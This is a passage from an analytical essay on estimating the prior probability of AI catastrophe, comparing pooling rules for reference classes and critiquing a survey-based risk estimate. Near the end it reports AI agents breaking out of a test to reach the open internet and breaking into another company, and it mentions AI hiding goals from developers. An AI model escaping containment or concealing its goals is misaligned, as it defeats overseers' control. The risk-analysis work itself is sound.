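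Yao and colleagues use a simple simulation to show how model averaging can go wrong. The data come from a bell curve centred on 3.4, and the eight candidate models are bell curves centred on each whole number from 1 to 8. As data accumulate, model averaging moves all the weight to the curve centred on 3, the nearest candidate, although a blend would predict better. When Yao and colleagues added more copies of the curve centred on 4, it gained weight and the predictions got worse. Duplicate reference classes cause the same problem. According to *Beyond Bayesian Model Averaging over Paths in Probabilistic Programs with Stochastic Support* (2023), the weights concentrate on one model too readily even when several predict about equally well, and a fresh sample from the same source can change which model gets the most weight.

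The weights are further distorted for AI catastrophe because each year that people survive moves weight towards the class with the lowest rate, whatever the true rate is. Given enough time, the method would put almost all the weight on the class of known extinction threats.

The alternative that Yao and colleagues recommend is stacking. It does not try to work out which model is true, and instead looks for the blend that would have predicted the data best. The analyst leaves out observation i, fits every model to the rest, and notes the probability q_ik that model k gives to the missing observation. After repeating this for all n observations, the analyst chooses the weights w_k that make the average logarithmic score S as high as possible:

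$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log\left(w_1 q_{i1} + w_2 q_{i2} + \dots + w_K q_{iK}\right)$$

The weights can't be negative and must add up to 1. Duplicating a model doesn't change the best blend, because a copy adds no new predictions. In another simulation, 15 variables influenced the outcome and each of 15 models used only one of them. Stacking predicted new data better than the alternatives, including model averaging, and its advantage lasted as the sample grew.

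But stacking needs outcomes even more than model averaging does. Yao and colleagues found it unstable in very small samples, and there is no sample for AI catastrophe. Applied to the ten quiet years, it would give all the weight to known threats, because that class makes survival most probable. The estimate for the next decade would then fall from 4.5% to 0.0011%. Model averaging at least keeps the starting weights when the data are weak.

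Stacking also cannot produce a risk estimate outside the range of the classes' own estimates. Yoo (2018), in *Discussion on Using Stacking to Average Bayesian Predictive Distributions*, notes that a weighted combination of models cannot reproduce a truth that is not itself such a combination. If AI combined the goals of an intelligent species with the speed of copied software, it could be more dangerous than any of the five classes, and no set of weights would then give a high enough estimate.

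For AI catastrophe, then, the weights stay close to the values the judges first chose. After ten years without a catastrophe, Judge A's weight on the species class would fall from 60% to 56%, and Judge B's from 5% to 4.3%. Judge A's weight would take about 200 years without a catastrophe to fall to the 5% that Judge B started with.

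## Choosing a rule for pooling the probabilities

A pooling rule combines the classes' rates and weights into one probability. The priors so far have come from arithmetic pooling, which takes the weighted average of the rates.

The main alternative is geometric pooling. It raises the odds for each class to the power of that class's weight and multiplies the results, which is the same as averaging the logarithms of the odds. If class *i* again has weight *wᵢ* and rate *rᵢ*, the pooled probability *P* is given by

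$$\frac{P}{1-P} = \prod_i \left(\frac{r_i}{1-r_i}\right)^{w_i}$$

If one adviser puts the chance of an event at 1% and another puts it at 10%, then with equal weights arithmetic pooling gives 5.5% and geometric pooling gives 3.2%.

In the five-class example with equal weights, arithmetic pooling gave 2.6%. For geometric pooling, the odds are 0.0717, 0.0410, 0.0234, 0.00072 and 0.000054. The fifth root of their product is 0.00485, which is a probability of 0.48%. Here are both rules with the two judges' weights as well:

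| Weights | Arithmetic | Geometric | Arithmetic, high-rate variant | Geometric, high-rate variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 2.6% | 0.48% | 14.7% | 0.94% |
| Judge A | 4.6% | 1.8% | 40.8% | 12.2% |
| Judge B | 2.6% | 1.1% | 5.6% | 1.3% |

At the lower species rate, either judge would change their prior more by switching rules than by adopting the other judge's weights.

The gap is much wider in Freitas-Groff's own results. With his weights, the fifty-year average is 3.75% under arithmetic pooling and 0.032% under geometric pooling, a factor of more than 100. He cites Jaime Sevilla, who recommends the geometric rule for pooling forecasts. Freitas-Groff applies the same rule twice, first to the entries within each class and then to the classes. For example, geometric averaging within the classes lowers the rate for product defects from 2.29% to 0.065% and the rate for known threats from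 0.0054% to 0.0004%. If the classes had equal weights, using the geometric rule at both stages would give about 0.09%. His weights widen the gap further because they favour species and known threats, which have the highest and lowest rates.

### What each rule preserves

Arithmetic pooling preserves marginal probabilities, so the pooled probability of an outcome doesn't depend on how finely the outcome is divided. Suppose AI could cause extinction through a takeover or through an accident. One reference class gives 8% for takeover and 0.1% for accident, and another gives the reverse, so both give 8.1% for extinction. Averaging each route separately gives 4.05% for each, which adds up to the same 8.1% as averaging the two totals.

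Geometric pooling also gives 8.1% if we pool the two totals for extinction. But if we list takeover, accident and survival as separate outcomes, pool each one, and rescale the results to sum to 100%, the total for extinction is 1.9%. A judge could therefore cut the prior by about three-quarters just by splitting extinction into two causes.

According to a theorem described in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (Dietrich and List, 2014), when there are more than two possible outcomes, arithmetic pooling is the only rule that meets two conditions. The pooled probability of each event must depend only on the individual probabilities of that event, and pooling must leave opinions unchanged when everyone already agrees. The weights have to be the same for every event. A judge who gave the species class more weight for takeovers and product defects more weight for accidents could get probabilities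 that don't add up to 1.

Geometric pooling has a different advantage, which statisticians call external Bayesianity. If new evidence has the same likelihood ratio for every class, updating each class's probability and then pooling gives the same result as pooling first and then updating. Genest showed in *A Characterization Theorem for Externally Bayesian Groups* that, under certain technical conditions, only geometric pooling has this property. Dietrich and List point out that without it, someone could influence the pooled probability by choosing when to disclose evidence.

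If evidence multiplies the odds by 3 in the high-rate variant with equal weights, pooling the five classes arithmetically and then updating gives 34%, while updating each class before averaging gives 21%.

Arithmetic pooling looks seriously flawed here only because the second calculation doesn't update the class weights. Evidence that is three times as probable if a catastrophe is coming is also more probable under a class with a high rate of catastrophe. The species class should therefore gain weight, by the same Bayesian rule that reduced its weight after ten quiet years. Its weight rises from 20% to 36%, and the average of the updated classes is then 34%, as it should be. Arithmetic pooling gives consistent answers as long as the weights are updated too, so external Bayesianity is only a weak reason to prefer the geometric rule here.

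### Zeros and their replacements

In geometric pooling, if any class with some weight has a rate of exactly zero, the product of the odds is zero, so the pooled probability is zero whatever the other classes' rates are. Similarly, a rate of exactly 100% makes the pooled probability 100%.

Several of Freitas-Groff's entries are zero, including nine of the twelve estimates for current AI systems. He therefore winsorises them before taking a geometric mean, which here means replacing each zero with the lowest non-zero value in the set. This avoids the veto, but the replacement then has a large influence on the result. If the rate for known threats in the five-class example were zero, equal weights would give:

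| What replaces the zero | Arithmetic | Geometric |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.6% | 0% |
| Next-lowest rate, 0.072% | 2.6% | 0.81% |
| One in a million | 2.6% | 0.22% |
| One in a billion | 2.6% | 0.055% |

Winsorising can also move the answer in the wrong direction, raising the pooled probability when the rate for one class falls. The real rate for known threats is 0.0054%, which gives a pooled probability of 0.48%. Lowering that rate to zero and then winsorising it raises the pooled probability to 0.81%.

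Something like this happened in Freitas-Groff's figures for current AI, where the geometric mean (0.139%) is higher than the arithmetic mean (0.072%). The arithmetic mean includes the nine zeros, but the geometric mean has the smallest positive estimate in place of each zero, so three-quarters of its entries are replacements.

Geometric pooling also handles probabilities just above zero badly. His known threats include the collapse of the vacuum of space, at 1 in 10^660. If that entry had a weight of 1% and the rest of the class had an average probability of about 0.0004%, geometric pooling would divide the class rate by more than three million. His table gives the minimum for the class as zero, probably because the spreadsheet could not store such a small number, so winsorising would have removed the problem by accident. Geometric pooling is a poor fit for lists of speculative risks because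 it needs such an accident to give a sensible answer.

### Rival classes and disagreeing forecasters

Suppose a hiker finds a mushroom that is equally likely to be either of two species. One species kills 10% of the people who eat it, and the other kills one in ten thousand. If many hikers in this situation ate their mushrooms, about 5% would die. Geometric pooling gives 0.33%, about fifteen times too low.

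If exactly one of the reference classes is the right model for AI, the law of total probability requires a weighted arithmetic mean of their probabilities. Each class's weight is the probability that it is the right one, as in Bayesian model averaging. The online essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* makes the same argument for models or experts when only one is reliable and nobody knows which.

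Probably none of the five classes is exactly right, but we can still divide the possibilities by which class AI most resembles. The law still applies, though the rates change. For the case where AI is most like the known threats, a judge should use a rate above 0.0054%, since AI could roughly resemble those threats and still be considerably more dangerous than an asteroid.

The case for geometric pooling comes mostly from research on combining people's opinions. *Combining Probability Distributions* (Genest and Zidek, 1986), the classic review, deals with the opinions of experts. One attraction of the rule is that it gives real weight to extreme forecasts. If one forecaster says 10% and another says 0.1%, arithmetic pooling gives about 5%, and the result is still about 5% if the second forecaster says one in a billion. Someone who gives such a low number may well know something, but their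 forecast has little effect on the arithmetic mean.

A commenter on the essay simulated experts who all watch the same evidence accumulate but stop watching at random times. The experts who stop later know more, and their forecasts tend to be closer to 0 or 1. Geometric pooling gives those forecasts more influence, and it beat arithmetic pooling across a wide range of settings. Commenters also report that geometric pooling does better on single yes-or-no questions on the forecasting platform Metaculus. However, *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* notes that arithmetic pooling is the most widely used rule in fields such as meteorology and medical diagnosis, and often beats more sophisticated methods.

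Practitioners sometimes pool reference classes and forecasters in the same way. *combining forecasts*, a set of notes for a forecasting course, averages across reference classes and then averages across forecasters using the same strategy. This probably does little harm in a quick forecast about next week's bestseller list, because the probabilities are close together and the two rules give nearly the same result.

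The analogy between reference classes and forecasters fails when the rates are this far apart. A forecaster who says 0.0054% has supposedly considered everything they know, including the possibility that they are wrong, and would accept a bet at about 18,500 to one. The rate for known threats is just the average of a list, and even someone who thought this was the best class for AI would be unlikely to take that bet. A very low rate also doesn't reflect more evidence about AI than the other rates do, whereas the experts who stop late in the simulation have seen more evidence than the rest.

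A low probability can also reflect ignorance. The essay considers a particular sequence of twenty coin flips. Someone who assumes the coin is fair gives the sequence a chance of about one in a million. Someone who gives it 10% must think they know something remarkable about the coin. The less extreme forecast therefore rests on a stronger claim about the coin, but geometric pooling would give it little influence.

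A better defence of geometric pooling uses the hierarchical model and assumes no real differences between the reference classes, so that each class's rate is an estimate of the same underlying rate. If each estimate is as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low, averaging on a logarithmic scale is the natural way to combine them. This assumption also makes Dietrich and List's conditions for geometric pooling easier to meet. They think it suits people who interpret the same information differently, and a single analyst who looks at AI in five ways has only one body of information.

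But even this defence doesn't lead to 0.48%, because that figure is an uncertain estimate of the rate. If we use the spread among the five classes to judge how far off the estimate could be, and average over the rates that remain plausible, the probability of catastrophe is about 1.2%. The defence also wrongly assumes that the five classes measure the same thing.

The choice of pooling rule also depends on what the estimate is for. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* pairs geometric pooling with the logarithmic score, which treats 1% and 0.01% as very different forecasts, and arithmetic pooling with a squared-error score, which barely distinguishes them. But someone deciding how much to spend on preventing a catastrophe cares about the expected loss, which is proportional to the probability. If there is a real chance that the right rate is 6.69%, learning that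 another candidate rate is one in a billion rather than one in a million should hardly change the budget.

Arithmetic pooling is therefore the better rule for combining the five classes, and the prior with equal weights remains 2.6%. Geometric pooling is more defensible within a class, when the entries are estimates of the same quantity. It would be wrong for the 67%, 16.8% and 0.93% in the species class, because those figures come from incompatible views about which newcomers count. A weakness of arithmetic pooling is that one high rate can account for most of the average.

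### Extremising

Some forecasting researchers go further and push the pooled probability away from 50%. This is called extremising, and the usual method is to raise the pooled odds to a power a greater than 1:

$$\frac{P'}{1-P'} = \left(\frac{P}{1-P}\right)^{a}$$

With a = 2, a forecast of 80% becomes 94%, and a forecast of 20% becomes 6%.

One reason to make a pooled probability more extreme than the average is that a group can know more than any of its members. Dietrich and List imagine a panel of climate experts who each put the probability of some event at 90%, based on separate private evidence. Together, this evidence should make the panel more than 90% sure. Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014) give the same reason in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*. Each forecaster is cautious because they know they have seen only part of the evidence, and averaging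 their forecasts keeps that caution. Their second reason is that probabilities can't go below 0 or above 1, so random errors near either end tend to pull the average towards the middle.

Extremising has worked well in forecasting tournaments. In *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014) used forecasts by more than 1,300 people on 69 geopolitical questions and found that an extremised geometric pool was more accurate than several common alternatives. According to *Aggregating forecasts*, the best powers ranged from about 1.16 to 3.92. These powers were fitted to the same data used to measure accuracy, so part of the improvement may come from hindsight.

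That range is far too wide to be useful for AI. Starting from the geometric pool of 0.48%, a power of 1.16 gives 0.21%, and a power of 3.92 gives about one in 1.2 billion, which is tens of thousands of times lower than the lowest of the five rates. In a tournament, researchers can choose the power by checking which one would have worked on questions with known answers, but there are no such questions for AI catastrophe.

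The main reason for extremising is to correct the caution of people who have each seen only part of the evidence. This doesn't apply to reference classes either, because a base rate, such as the one for car recalls, isn't somebody's cautious opinion. Random error near zero could still inflate an average of class rates, but Baron and colleagues think it affects the median and the average of log odds much less. That is at most a reason to consider using one of those two to pool noisy estimates of the same rate.

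It isn't even clear whether the pooled probability should be higher or lower than the individual estimates. *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives the example of two experts who gather independent evidence and both arrive at 25%. If they started from 50%, each found evidence against the claim, and the combined probability is 10%. If they started from 10%, each found evidence for it, and the combined probability is 50%. The direction of the adjustment therefore depends on the prior, which is what the pooling was supposed to provide for AI catastrophe.

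## Checking whether one pessimistic class decides the result

Under arithmetic pooling, a class with a high rate can have a lot of influence even at a small weight. No rate is below zero, so the other classes can't cancel what it adds. If class *i* has weight *wᵢ* and rate *rᵢ*, the pooled probability *P* is at least

$$P \ge w_i\, r_i$$

A judge who puts 10% of the weight on a class with a rate of 50% has a prior of at least 5%, even if every other rate is zero. The share of the average that comes from class *i* is

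$$s_i = \frac{w_i\, r_i}{\sum_j w_j\, r_j}$$

In the five-class example, each class has a fifth of the weight, but the species class supplies 51% of the prior. In the high-rate variant, it supplies 91%, and the prior rises from 2.6% to 14.7%. This is tail dominance, in which one high-probability component supplies most of the average despite its small weight.

Judge B gave the species class a weight of only 5%. The class accounts for 13% of B's prior at the lower species rate, but 60% at the higher rate of 67%. It also accounts for 98% of Judge A's prior in the high-rate variant, which is unsurprising because A gave it most of the weight.

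The weight at which a class starts to dominate is easy to work out. Let *m* be the average rate of the other classes. The class supplies half of the prior when *w r* = (1 − *w*) *m*, which gives

$$w = \frac{m}{r + m}$$

The other four classes have an average rate of 1.58%. The species class therefore supplies half of the prior at a weight of 19% if its rate is 6.69%, or at a weight of 2.3% if its rate is 67%.

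### Why optimistic classes have less effect

An optimistic class can't lower an arithmetic average in the same way. A class with a rate of zero and a weight of 10% lowers the average of the others by a tenth. If the species class has the same weight and a rate of 67%, it raises their average about fivefold, from 1.58% to 8.1%.

Under geometric pooling, by contrast, the high-rate variant raises the prior only from 0.48% to 0.94%, but rates near zero can dominate the result. Rates near 100% could also dominate by pulling the prior up, but lists of possible catastrophes contain hardly any.

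### Testing for dominance

The simplest test is to remove each class in turn and share its weight equally among the rest:

| Class removed | Arithmetic | Arithmetic, high-rate variant | Geometric | Geometric, high-rate variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.6% | 14.7% | 0.48% | 0.94% |
| Species | 1.6% | 1.6% | 0.25% | 0.25% |
| Inventions | 2.3% | 17.3% | 0.28% | 0.65% |
| Defects | 2.7% | 17.8% | 0.33% | 0.75% |
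| Current AI | 3.2% | 18.3% | 0.78% | 1.8% |
| Known threats | 3.2% | 18.3% | 1.5% | 3.3% |

The arithmetic prior of 2.6% is fairly robust, since removing any single class cuts it by less than half. The high-rate prior depends heavily on the species class and falls by a factor of nine without it. The geometric priors depend most on the known-threats class, and removing it at least triples them.

This test can miss a dominant class that has a duplicate. In the high-rate variant, splitting the species class into continents and islands raised the prior to 23.4%. Removing one of the two lowers it to 14.7%, which looks tolerable, but removing both lowers it to 1.6%. Classes that rest on the same evidence should therefore be removed together.

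Removing a class is a drastic change, and few people think the species class deserves no weight at all. Varying its weight shows how precisely a judge needs to know it. Here the other four classes share the remaining weight equally:

| Weight of species class | Prior at 6.69% | Share from species | Prior at 67% | Share from species |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6% | 4% | 2.2% | 30% |
| 5% | 1.8% | 18% | 4.8% | 69% |
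| 10% | 2.1% | 32% | 8.1% | 83% |
| 20% | 2.6% | 51% | 14.7% | 91% |

Giving the pessimistic class a weight of 20% instead of 5% triples the prior if the class has the higher rate, but makes little difference if it has the lower one. Nobody can justify a weight for this class to within a few percentage points.

Comparing the mean with the median also helps. The median of the five rates is 2.29%, close to the mean of 2.6%. In the high-rate variant, the median is still 2.29% but the mean is 14.7%, a clear sign of tail dominance. The median is not a good replacement for the mean, though, because it would stay at 2.29% even if the species rate were 100%.

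A few pessimistic entries can also decide the rate within a class, and these tests won't detect this. A large gap between the arithmetic and geometric means of the entries is a warning sign. For threatening inventions, Freitas-Groff gives an arithmetic mean of 3.94% and a geometric mean of 2.78%, so no entry has too much influence. For species, he gives 6.69% and 0.52%, so a few high entries supply most of the class rate. The five-class prior is therefore less robust than the removal test suggests. He says we should worry more about AI the more we anchor on what humans did to other animals.

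### The case for accepting dominance

Tail dominance can be appropriate, because the expected loss depends on the mean. If there really is a 20% chance that the right rate is 67%, that possibility should account for most of the spending. Similarly, nearly all of the expected payout on a homeowner's fire insurance comes from the small chance of a fire.

Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg give a further reason in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). When an argument concludes that a risk is tiny, the chance that the argument is flawed can matter more than the risk it calculates. Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the argument is sound. Then

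$$P(X) = P(X \mid A)\,P(A) + P(X \mid \neg A)\,P(\neg A)$$

where ¬A means that the argument is flawed. Their main example is the safety of particle colliders. Suppose physicists calculate a one in a billion chance of disaster, the calculation has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the risk would then be one in a thousand. The total risk is about one in a million, a thousand times the calculated figure. Serious errors do happen in careful work. The designers of the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb, which the United States tested in 1954, wrongly treated one form of lithium as inert, and the explosion was about two and a half times as powerful as they had predicted.

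For the same reason, it is hard to keep a very low prior for AI. A sceptic who is 99% sure that known extinction threats are the right class, but accepts a 1% chance that AI is like a new species, has a prior of 0.99 × 0.0054% + 0.01 × 6.69%, or 0.072%. That is 13 times the rate for known threats. The species class supplies more than half of the prior unless the sceptic is more than 99.9% sure of the known-threats class. A pessimist who starts from 67% and allows a 1% chance of being wrong barely has to change that figure.

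But the formula needs a value for P(X | ¬A), the risk if the argument is flawed, which is often the hardest number to find. A mistake in a safety argument doesn't show that the activity is dangerous. If the collider calculation is wrong, we should use the risk estimate we would have had without it, which might also be very small. The sceptic's figure of 0.072% likewise depends on using 6.69% for the alternative.

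The economist Martin Weitzman made a related argument about climate change in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009). We have little evidence about extreme warming, so we can't rule it out, and its probability may fall only slowly as we consider higher temperatures. If damage grows faster than the probability falls, the worst outcomes dominate the expected loss. For example, if each step of warming is half as likely as the one before but three times as harmful, it adds 1.5 times as much expected harm, and the total has no limit. The economist William Nordhaus replied that this result requires special assumptions, including that people can't learn about the danger and act in time.

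Weitzman's total can grow without limit because there is no limit on the damage. In the five-class example, the outcome is always human extinction and only its probability varies, so a class can't add more to the prior than its own weight. The mean therefore can't become infinite, though it can still depend too heavily on one class.

### Pascal's mugging

The main objection to letting one class dominate the result is that anyone can invent an extreme class and ask you to give it a little weight. This problem resembles Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment that Yudkowsky proposed and Nick Bostrom later developed. A mugger without a weapon asks for your wallet and promises an enormous reward tomorrow. You think he is almost certainly lying, but he can always raise the promised reward until the expected value favours paying him. Something has gone wrong if a person can control your decisions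 just by naming larger numbers.

A class can't add more than its own weight to the prior, which gives some protection. Even a class with a rate of 100% adds only 0.1 percentage points at a weight of 0.1%. That hardly matters next to a prior of 2.6%, but it would matter to someone whose prior was 0.0054%. With eight billion lives at stake, 0.1 points is also eight million expected deaths. And a mugger could propose a hundred such classes instead of one.

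One reply is to give a class no weight until it has support that doesn't depend on its alarming rate. It seems reasonable to require that people recorded the cases for some reason other than making a point about AI, and that there is a causal reason to think AI resembles the cases in the ways that matter. A class of films in which robots attack their makers would have a very high rate, but it fails both requirements because screenwriters choose endings to attract audiences.

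The species class passes because palaeontologists studied mammoths for reasons unrelated to AI, and because goals and a capability gap are plausible causes of harm. Freitas-Groff argues that reference classes give a non-speculative reason for concern, so the risk from AI is not a case of Pascal's mugging. He adds that most of the classes do not support a probability of doom above one half.

The 67% rate has weaker support than the species class itself, because it depends on treating humans as the only relevant newcomer. A judge can accept the class and still require a separate argument for using 67% rather than 16.8%. If the classes are weighted equally, using 16.8% lowers the prior from 14.7% to 4.6%.

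Demanding support has a drawback, because giving a class zero weight means being certain that it is irrelevant. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg warn against that kind of certainty. A compromise is to give all the unsupported possibilities one small shared weight, so that inventing more of them doesn't increase their influence. But if that weight is 2% and the assumed rate is 50%, the five-class prior still rises from 2.6% to 3.5%. People would then argue about the 2% and the 50% with even less evidence than they have for the classes. The rule does stop a mugger from gaining influence by repetition, which is probably as much as such a rule can do.

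### The argument of "'Dissolving' AI Risk"

Alex Bates argues in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* that a few high estimates make the average risk misleading. He combines people's opinions, but averaging reference classes has the same problem. He estimates the risk of a catastrophe from out-of-control artificial general intelligence (AGI) at 1.6%, and claims that the risk is more likely than not below 3%.

Bates started with a model by Joe Carlsmith, in which six things all have to happen for AI to cause an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith multiplied his probabilities for the six steps to get about 5% by 2070, and later raised his estimate to about 10%. Bates adapted the steps, dropped the deadline, assumed that AGI gets built, and surveyed 42 readers of online forums where people discuss AI risk. Fourteen described themselves as at least marginally expert. Each probability below assumes that the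 earlier steps have happened:

| Step | All respondents | Self-described experts |
|---|---|---|
| Strong incentives to build and use AGI | 97.2% | 95.1% |
| Aligned AI much harder to build than misaligned AI that still looks attractive to deploy | 72.8% | 75.6% |
| Nobody deliberately gives the AGI a catastrophic task | 62.5% | 69.3% |
| AGI meets inputs that give it the power to do great damage | 85.1% | 85.9% |
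| Its power grows until it permanently disempowers almost everyone | 57.0% | 75.9% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% | 91.1% |
| **Product of the six** | **18.7%** | **29.6%** |

"Aligned" here means having goals compatible with human interests, though Bates found that respondents understood the word in different ways. When he asked directly for the overall risk, the averages were 23.2% and 39.1%.

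He then used a method that Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Ord had applied to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no aliens when common estimates suggest there should be many. If a coin flip decides whether there are ten billion alien civilisations or none, the average is five billion, but an empty sky would not be surprising. An average can therefore be a poor guide to what we should expect to see.

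For AI, Bates picked one respondent's answer at random for each of the six steps and multiplied the answers together, repeating this 5,000 times. The six answers usually came from six different people. A single low answer can greatly reduce the product. Six answers of 60% give about 5%, but replacing one of them with 10% brings the product below 1%. Raising any one of the other answers can't make up for this, because no answer can exceed 100%.

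About 51% of the 5,000 products were below 3%, and about 5% were at least 50%. Their arithmetic mean was 9.65%. The 1.6% is their geometric mean, calculated from the odds.

The claim that the risk is more likely than not to be below 3% rests only on that 51%. It fails in both of Bates's alternative tests. Only about 35% to 40% of the products were below 3% when he used the self-described experts alone, or when he used the figures from Carlsmith and his reviewers with their odds raised by half.

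### What is wrong with the 1.6%

A commenter on *Dissolving AI Risk* pointed out that 1.6% is too low to fit the simulation it came from. In 7.6% of the simulated worlds, the risk is above 35%. If 7.6% is the chance that we live in such a world, the total risk is at least 0.076 × 35%, or 2.7%. A reference class sets a minimum for the combined prior in the same way. Bates replied that he only weakly preferred the geometric mean and that the distribution was the important part.

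Most of the fall from 18.7% to 1.6% comes from the way he took averages. When the answers for different steps are independent draws, the average of their products equals the product of their averages:

$$E[p_1 p_2 \cdots p_6] = E[p_1]\,E[p_2] \cdots E[p_6]$$

Here *p₁* to *p₆* are the answers drawn for the six steps, and *E* is the arithmetic mean. Spread in the answers therefore doesn't lower the mean risk. When a commenter asked Bates to multiply the arithmetic means of the survey answers, he got 9.74%, almost exactly the simulated mean. His original 18.7% was higher because he had averaged each step geometrically, which gives extra influence to answers near 100%. Averaging the products geometrically lowered the final figure because it gives extra influence to products near zero.

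Mixing different people's answers can also make the combined estimate too low. Commenters imagined one person who gives 10% for each of six steps and another who gives 99%. Their overall estimates are one in a million and 94%, which average 47%. If we instead pick one person's answer at random for each step, the average product is only 2.6%. Picking at random treats their six disagreements as unrelated, when probably one of them is simply more optimistic about AI.

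Bates called this the strongest argument against his method. He found that the correlations between answers were modest and mostly involved the alignment step. Multiplying each person's own six answers gave a geometric mean of 2.3% instead of 1.6%, a difference he considered tolerable. But the geometric mean is a poor test, because the logarithm of a product is a sum, and the average of a sum doesn't depend on whether its parts are correlated. The arithmetic means differ much more, at 17.3% for each person's own answers and 9.65% for the mixed ones. Missing answers explain some of the gap, but mixing seems to have removed much of the pessimists' view.

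A few very low answers also strongly influence the 1.6%. Only ten of the 42 respondents gave any step a probability below 10%, and five of them supplied 14 of the 19 such answers. When Bates dropped the most extreme answers at a commenter's suggestion, the geometric mean rose to about 7%. (He mentions removing the lowest 10% of answers, but it's unclear whether he also removed the highest.) He agreed that he had overlooked an important limitation. This is tail dominance in a geometric mean, caused by a few optimists rather than by the mammoths.

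Other critics objected to the six-step model itself, which tends to produce low numbers because it requires every step to happen and leaves out other routes to catastrophe. One commenter multiplied six random numbers between 10% and 90%, which gives about 1.6% on average without any information about AI. Bates replied that he had found only one published model with probabilities for each step, and that critics who thought it wrong should publish their own. The lack of alternatives doesn't make the six-step model accurate, though his request is fair. He also acknowledged that the model assumes people build only one AGI, when containing one might not mean containing the next.

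The 1.6% figure also isn't a good summary of what the respondents believe, since Bates says almost all of them put the overall risk higher. Another commenter cited a separate 2021 survey of people working on long-term AI risk, in which the lowest of 44 answers was 1.9%. People who choose to work on a danger probably take it more seriously than most, so both groups may be too pessimistic. But that would be a reason to survey other people, since averaging the same answers differently can't correct for it.

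It is also unclear what the simulated worlds represent. One person might say 50% because they think our survival depends on luck nobody can predict. Another might say 50% because they think alignment is either easy or nearly impossible and don't know which. Only the second person believes we already live in either a safe world or a dangerous one, but the survey records the same answer for both. The spread of answers shows how much people disagree, which is different from the chance that the risk is really below 3%.

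Bates is more convincing when he argues that the distribution matters for deciding what to do. He gives the example of a house with roughly a 10% chance of catching fire each year. A builder then reveals that the risk is 50% if an electrician called Smith did the wiring, and about 1% otherwise. These figures imply about an 18% chance that Smith did it, and that possibility accounts for 92% of the average risk. An insurer who can't find out should charge for the full 10%. The owner should find out who did the wiring, because it is worth replacing if the risk is 50% but not if it is 1%.

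Bates thinks the most useful question to answer about AI is whether people could contain a system that was trying to take power. Respondents who called themselves experts differed most from the rest on that step, and it distinguished his safe worlds from his dangerous ones better than most other steps did.

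## Updating the combined prior as skilled forecasters do

The prior of 2.6% leaves out almost everything people know about AI itself. *Superforecasting* (2015), by Tetlock and Dan Gardner, describes how the superforecasters, who had the best records in Tetlock's tournaments, add such knowledge to a base rate. They start with the base rate, try other reference classes to see how far the answer moves, adjust for the details of the case, and average their answer with other people's.

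One example in the book is estimating how likely a family, the Renzettis, are to have a pet. They live in a small house with a five-year-old son and a widowed grandmother. A superforecaster starts from the share of American households with a pet, which Tetlock and Gardner give as 62%, and thinks about the family afterwards. Most people start from the family, and perhaps imagine the boy begging for a dog.

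### Turning the adjustment into a likelihood ratio

Nobody else can check an adjustment made by feel, so it helps to write it as a likelihood ratio. Suppose households with pets are 1.5 times as likely to include a young child as households without pets. Learning that the Renzettis have a young child then raises the odds that they have a pet from 0.62 / 0.38 = 1.63 to 2.45, a probability of 71%.

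The same step works for the five-class prior. With a prior of 2.6%, a ratio of 3 gives 7.4% and a ratio of 10 gives 21%. Other priors respond differently to the same evidence:

| Starting point | Prior | Ratio 1/3 | Ratio 3 | Ratio 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known threats alone | 0.0054% | 0.0018% | 0.016% | 0.054% |
| Five classes, equal weights | 2.6% | 0.88% | 7.4% | 21% |
| Five classes, Judge A's weights | 4.6% | 1.6% | 12.7% | 33% |
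| High-rate variant, equal weights | 14.7% | 5.4% | 34% | 63% |

To get from 2.6% to 50%, a forecaster needs evidence that is about 37 times as probable if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. If they started from the prior based on known threats alone, that ratio would have to be about 18,500.

Choosing the ratio is the hard part. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into another AI company, Hugging Face, during a test, without the knowledge of the researchers running it. According to Insider.gr, a Greek news site that carried Bloomberg's account, hundreds of AI agents had coordinated to reach the open internet. A pessimist might think such an incident had a 60% chance of happening by now if superhuman AI will cause extinction and a 20% chance if it won't, a ratio of 3. An optimist might say that capable agents in a badly built test would break out either way, and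 put the chances at 45% and 40%. That ratio is about 1.1, which raises the prior only to 2.9%.

The ratio could even be below 1. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute's report on a survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public, found that some forecasters expected warning events to lead to protective rules before anything killed a tenth of humanity. If they are right, a world with an alarming incident in 2026 may be safer than one in which the first visible failure comes later.

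### Counting the same feature twice

Suppose the superforecaster had started from the pet rate among households with young children, which is 71% on the assumption above. Multiplying the odds by 1.5 because the Renzettis have a young child would then give 79%, but this would count the child twice, once in the choice of reference class and once as evidence.

The same mistake is easy to make with weighted classes. Judge A gave the species class a weight of 0.6 partly because A expects advanced AI to pursue goals. Compared with equal weights, A's weights raise the odds of catastrophe by a factor of 1.8. If A then cites that expectation again as new evidence and multiplies the odds by 3, the probability becomes 12.7%. The same update from equal weights gives 7.4%. In the high-rate variant, the two figures are 67% and 34%.

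The ratio should therefore compare how probable the evidence is for someone who already accepts whatever went into the weights. If *E* is the evidence, *H* the hypothesis of a catastrophe and *F* the features used in weighting, it is

$$L = \frac{P(E \mid H, F)}{P(E \mid \neg H, F)}$$

If a judge has already assumed that AI pursues goals, finding that it does was nearly certain under either hypothesis, so *L* is close to 1. Evidence that AI hides its goals from its developers could still have a ratio well above 1, because A's weights didn't assume that. A judge can just as legitimately start from equal weights and treat goals as evidence later, but shouldn't count them twice. To avoid this, the judge can keep the list of features from the weighting step and check each new argument against it.

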